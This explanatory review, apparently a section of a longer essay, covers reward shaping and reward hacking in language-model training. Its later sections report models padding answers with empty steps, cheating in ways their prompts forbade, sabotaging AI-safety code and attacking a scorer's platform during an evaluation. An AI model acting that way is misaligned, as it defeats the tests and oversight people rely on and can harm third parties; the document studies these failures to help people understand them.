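The training objective draws the earlier episodes from the previous version of the model, so each new episode earns a bonus for its own progress but none for the progress it makes possible later. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of success. A direct approach raises this to 50% and then to 60%, while a slower one lowers it to 20% before raising it to 90%. The slower approach earns the larger bonus over the whole answer, 0.6 compared with 0.3, but its first episode earns −0.1, while the first episode of the direct approach earns 0.2. If the bonus has weight α and is added to the final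 chance of success, the first episode scores 0.9 − 0.1α under the slower approach and 0.6 + 0.2α under the direct one. The objective therefore favours the slower approach only if α is below 1.

Qu and colleagues tested MRT on five sets of maths problems, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The weaker model's average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with the outcome reward alone and to 47.1% with the progress bonus. The other model had already had a round of reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with the outcome reward alone and to 55.9% with the bonus. A penalty for long answers lowered that model's accuracy to 50.8%. The gains from MRT are small in absolute terms, and MRT needs more computation during training.

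Before designing the bonus, they examined a larger model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On problems where it used more than 40 episodes, extra episodes did not consistently raise its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Taking a majority vote after fewer episodes often worked better. The model used its context poorly, but this is not clearly a failure of transfer, because the reward was still for a correct answer and the problems may have resembled those in training.

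### Paying for each step of reasoning

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a solution. Developers can use these scores as a dense reward, but adding them up creates the same problem as the raw 1/d reward in the corridor. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained a small language model on maths problems. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, an opening step that only stated an intention to understand the pattern scored 0.98, and the whole solution had a return of 146.

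The labelling method helps explain the high scores. Another model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step after correct work does not stop a completion from reaching the right answer, so the rule can label it correct. In the training runs, a right answer added 5 to the return, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each were worth more than solving the problem.

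Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to the first step's score, 0.9, and adding steps at the end cannot increase this total.

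| Training reward | Accuracy on the MATH test set |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers plus raw step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Correct answers plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers plus both | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse but improved little on the reward for correct answers alone. With a much stronger model, accuracy was 83.2% with that reward alone and 83.4% with both repairs.

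Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, but it lacks the same guarantee because the model chooses the first step and that step's score stays in the return. Suppose one opening scores 0.98 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to one 65% of the time. The expected returns are 3.98 and 3.75, so the opening that produces fewer right answers gets more reward.

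Delta also leaves an incentive to keep writing. Learning algorithms usually credit a step with the rewards from that point onwards. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer, except at the last step, where no score is added. Another empty step with a score of 0.9 therefore receives more credit than finishing, because the 0.9 is deducted from the reward for the step before it. Adding Clip removes this advantage, since no clipped score is above zero.

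*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tries a different fix, valuing a solution by its lowest-scoring step so that repeating a good step cannot raise the value. With summed scores, the model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it had before training. With the lowest score, the best version of the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training only on verified answers.

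Hacking returned at around step 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as thanking the user. The process reward model scored these highly because it judged each step without information about whether a solution would follow. Giving the model verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. But when another model was trained with doubled step rewards, training collapsed within five updates, after the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both repetition and extremely short reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking.

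All of this is ordinary reward hacking. The faulty reward was present throughout training and the model got better at collecting it, so the failure did not require any change between training and test.

### What potentials can do for language models

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses potentials explicitly and gives the usual conditions for a history potential, including that it end at zero. Many methods for training language models give each complete answer a single total reward and compare the totals of several answers to the same question. Without discounting, a potential that ends at zero adds the same constant to every total, so the shaping cancels out in the comparison and has no effect. A bonus can influence this kind of training only if its total differs between answers.

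*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. When the differences between steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the bonus for the finished response. That bonus varies between responses, so cancellation alone cannot justify the claim.

*Tev* (2026) gives up the guarantee so that it can reward agents for partial progress. It keeps a weaker protection, under which any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any that fails. This rules out the corridor's failure, but it may not help an agent that is unsure of success. Suppose stopping early is worth 0.8, while continuing gives a 60% chance of 1 and otherwise leaves 0.3. Continuing is worth 0.72 on average, so the agent does better by stopping, like the robot arm that held its brick.

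Papers also disagree about potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) asserts that the guarantee survives such changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if developers update the potential together with the policy. Whether the guarantee holds for a given implementation depends on whether that implementation meets Devlin and Kudenko's condition.

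### Does learned cheating carry over to new tasks?

A language model that learns to game one reward might also game others. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several other models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating in short tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then exploited flawed scoring in new settings, for example by choosing less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also gave some harmful answers unrelated to scoring. The researchers also trained models on honest answers to the same requests, which helps separate the effect of the cheating from that of fine-tuning. They consider the evidence preliminary because the models copied written examples instead of discovering the exploits through reinforcement learning.

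Another fine-tuning experiment varied how much harm the cheating required. It used 8,993 tasks generated by a language model. Each prompt explained how the reward would be calculated and made clear that the exploit was forbidden. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on about 750 responses that earned the highest reward in tasks where cheating required minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks that required serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. A second test added monitoring that was absent from the training tasks, and the rate rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant change in that test.

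The designers included tasks in which honest behaviour earned the highest reward, to test whether the model cheated only when cheating increased its reward. This control is weak, because human checkers found that only 16 of the 25 such tasks they examined worked as intended, compared with 22 of 25 exploitable tasks. All the tasks also shared a format, so the model may have learned to maximise reward in prompts of this kind without acquiring a broader tendency to do so.

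Even so, the result is almost the opposite of what happened with the bandit. That policy failed because it could not respond to an unfamiliar reward function, whereas GPT-4.1 read descriptions of new reward functions and became better at maximising them, including in ways the prompts forbade. The harm came from how well the learned strategy transferred, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a loss of the ability to adapt.

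In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model information about possible exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's own coding environments, where it learned to use the exploits. The model also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Later safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations but left problems in tasks where it acted as an agent.

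The most informative comparison varied what the model was told about cheating during training. When the instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The full effect therefore depended on what the training context implied about the exploits, not only on learning them. The researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose environments that allowed them, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training.

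### Cheating during use

The studies of fine-tuning concern habits that models acquire when their weights change. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a model with fixed weights can learn through its context to exploit a reward signal during deployment. This is the closest counterpart to an RL² policy that adapts to a misspecified test reward.

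Cheating now makes it difficult to measure what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the results robust. The spread shows how much reward hacking can distort an evaluation, but it is not evidence that the model failed to adapt to an unfamiliar reward.

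During an evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Meta-RL also trains a policy to find out what earns reward in a new task. To tell whether training on many scored tasks taught the agents this strategy, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in that training.
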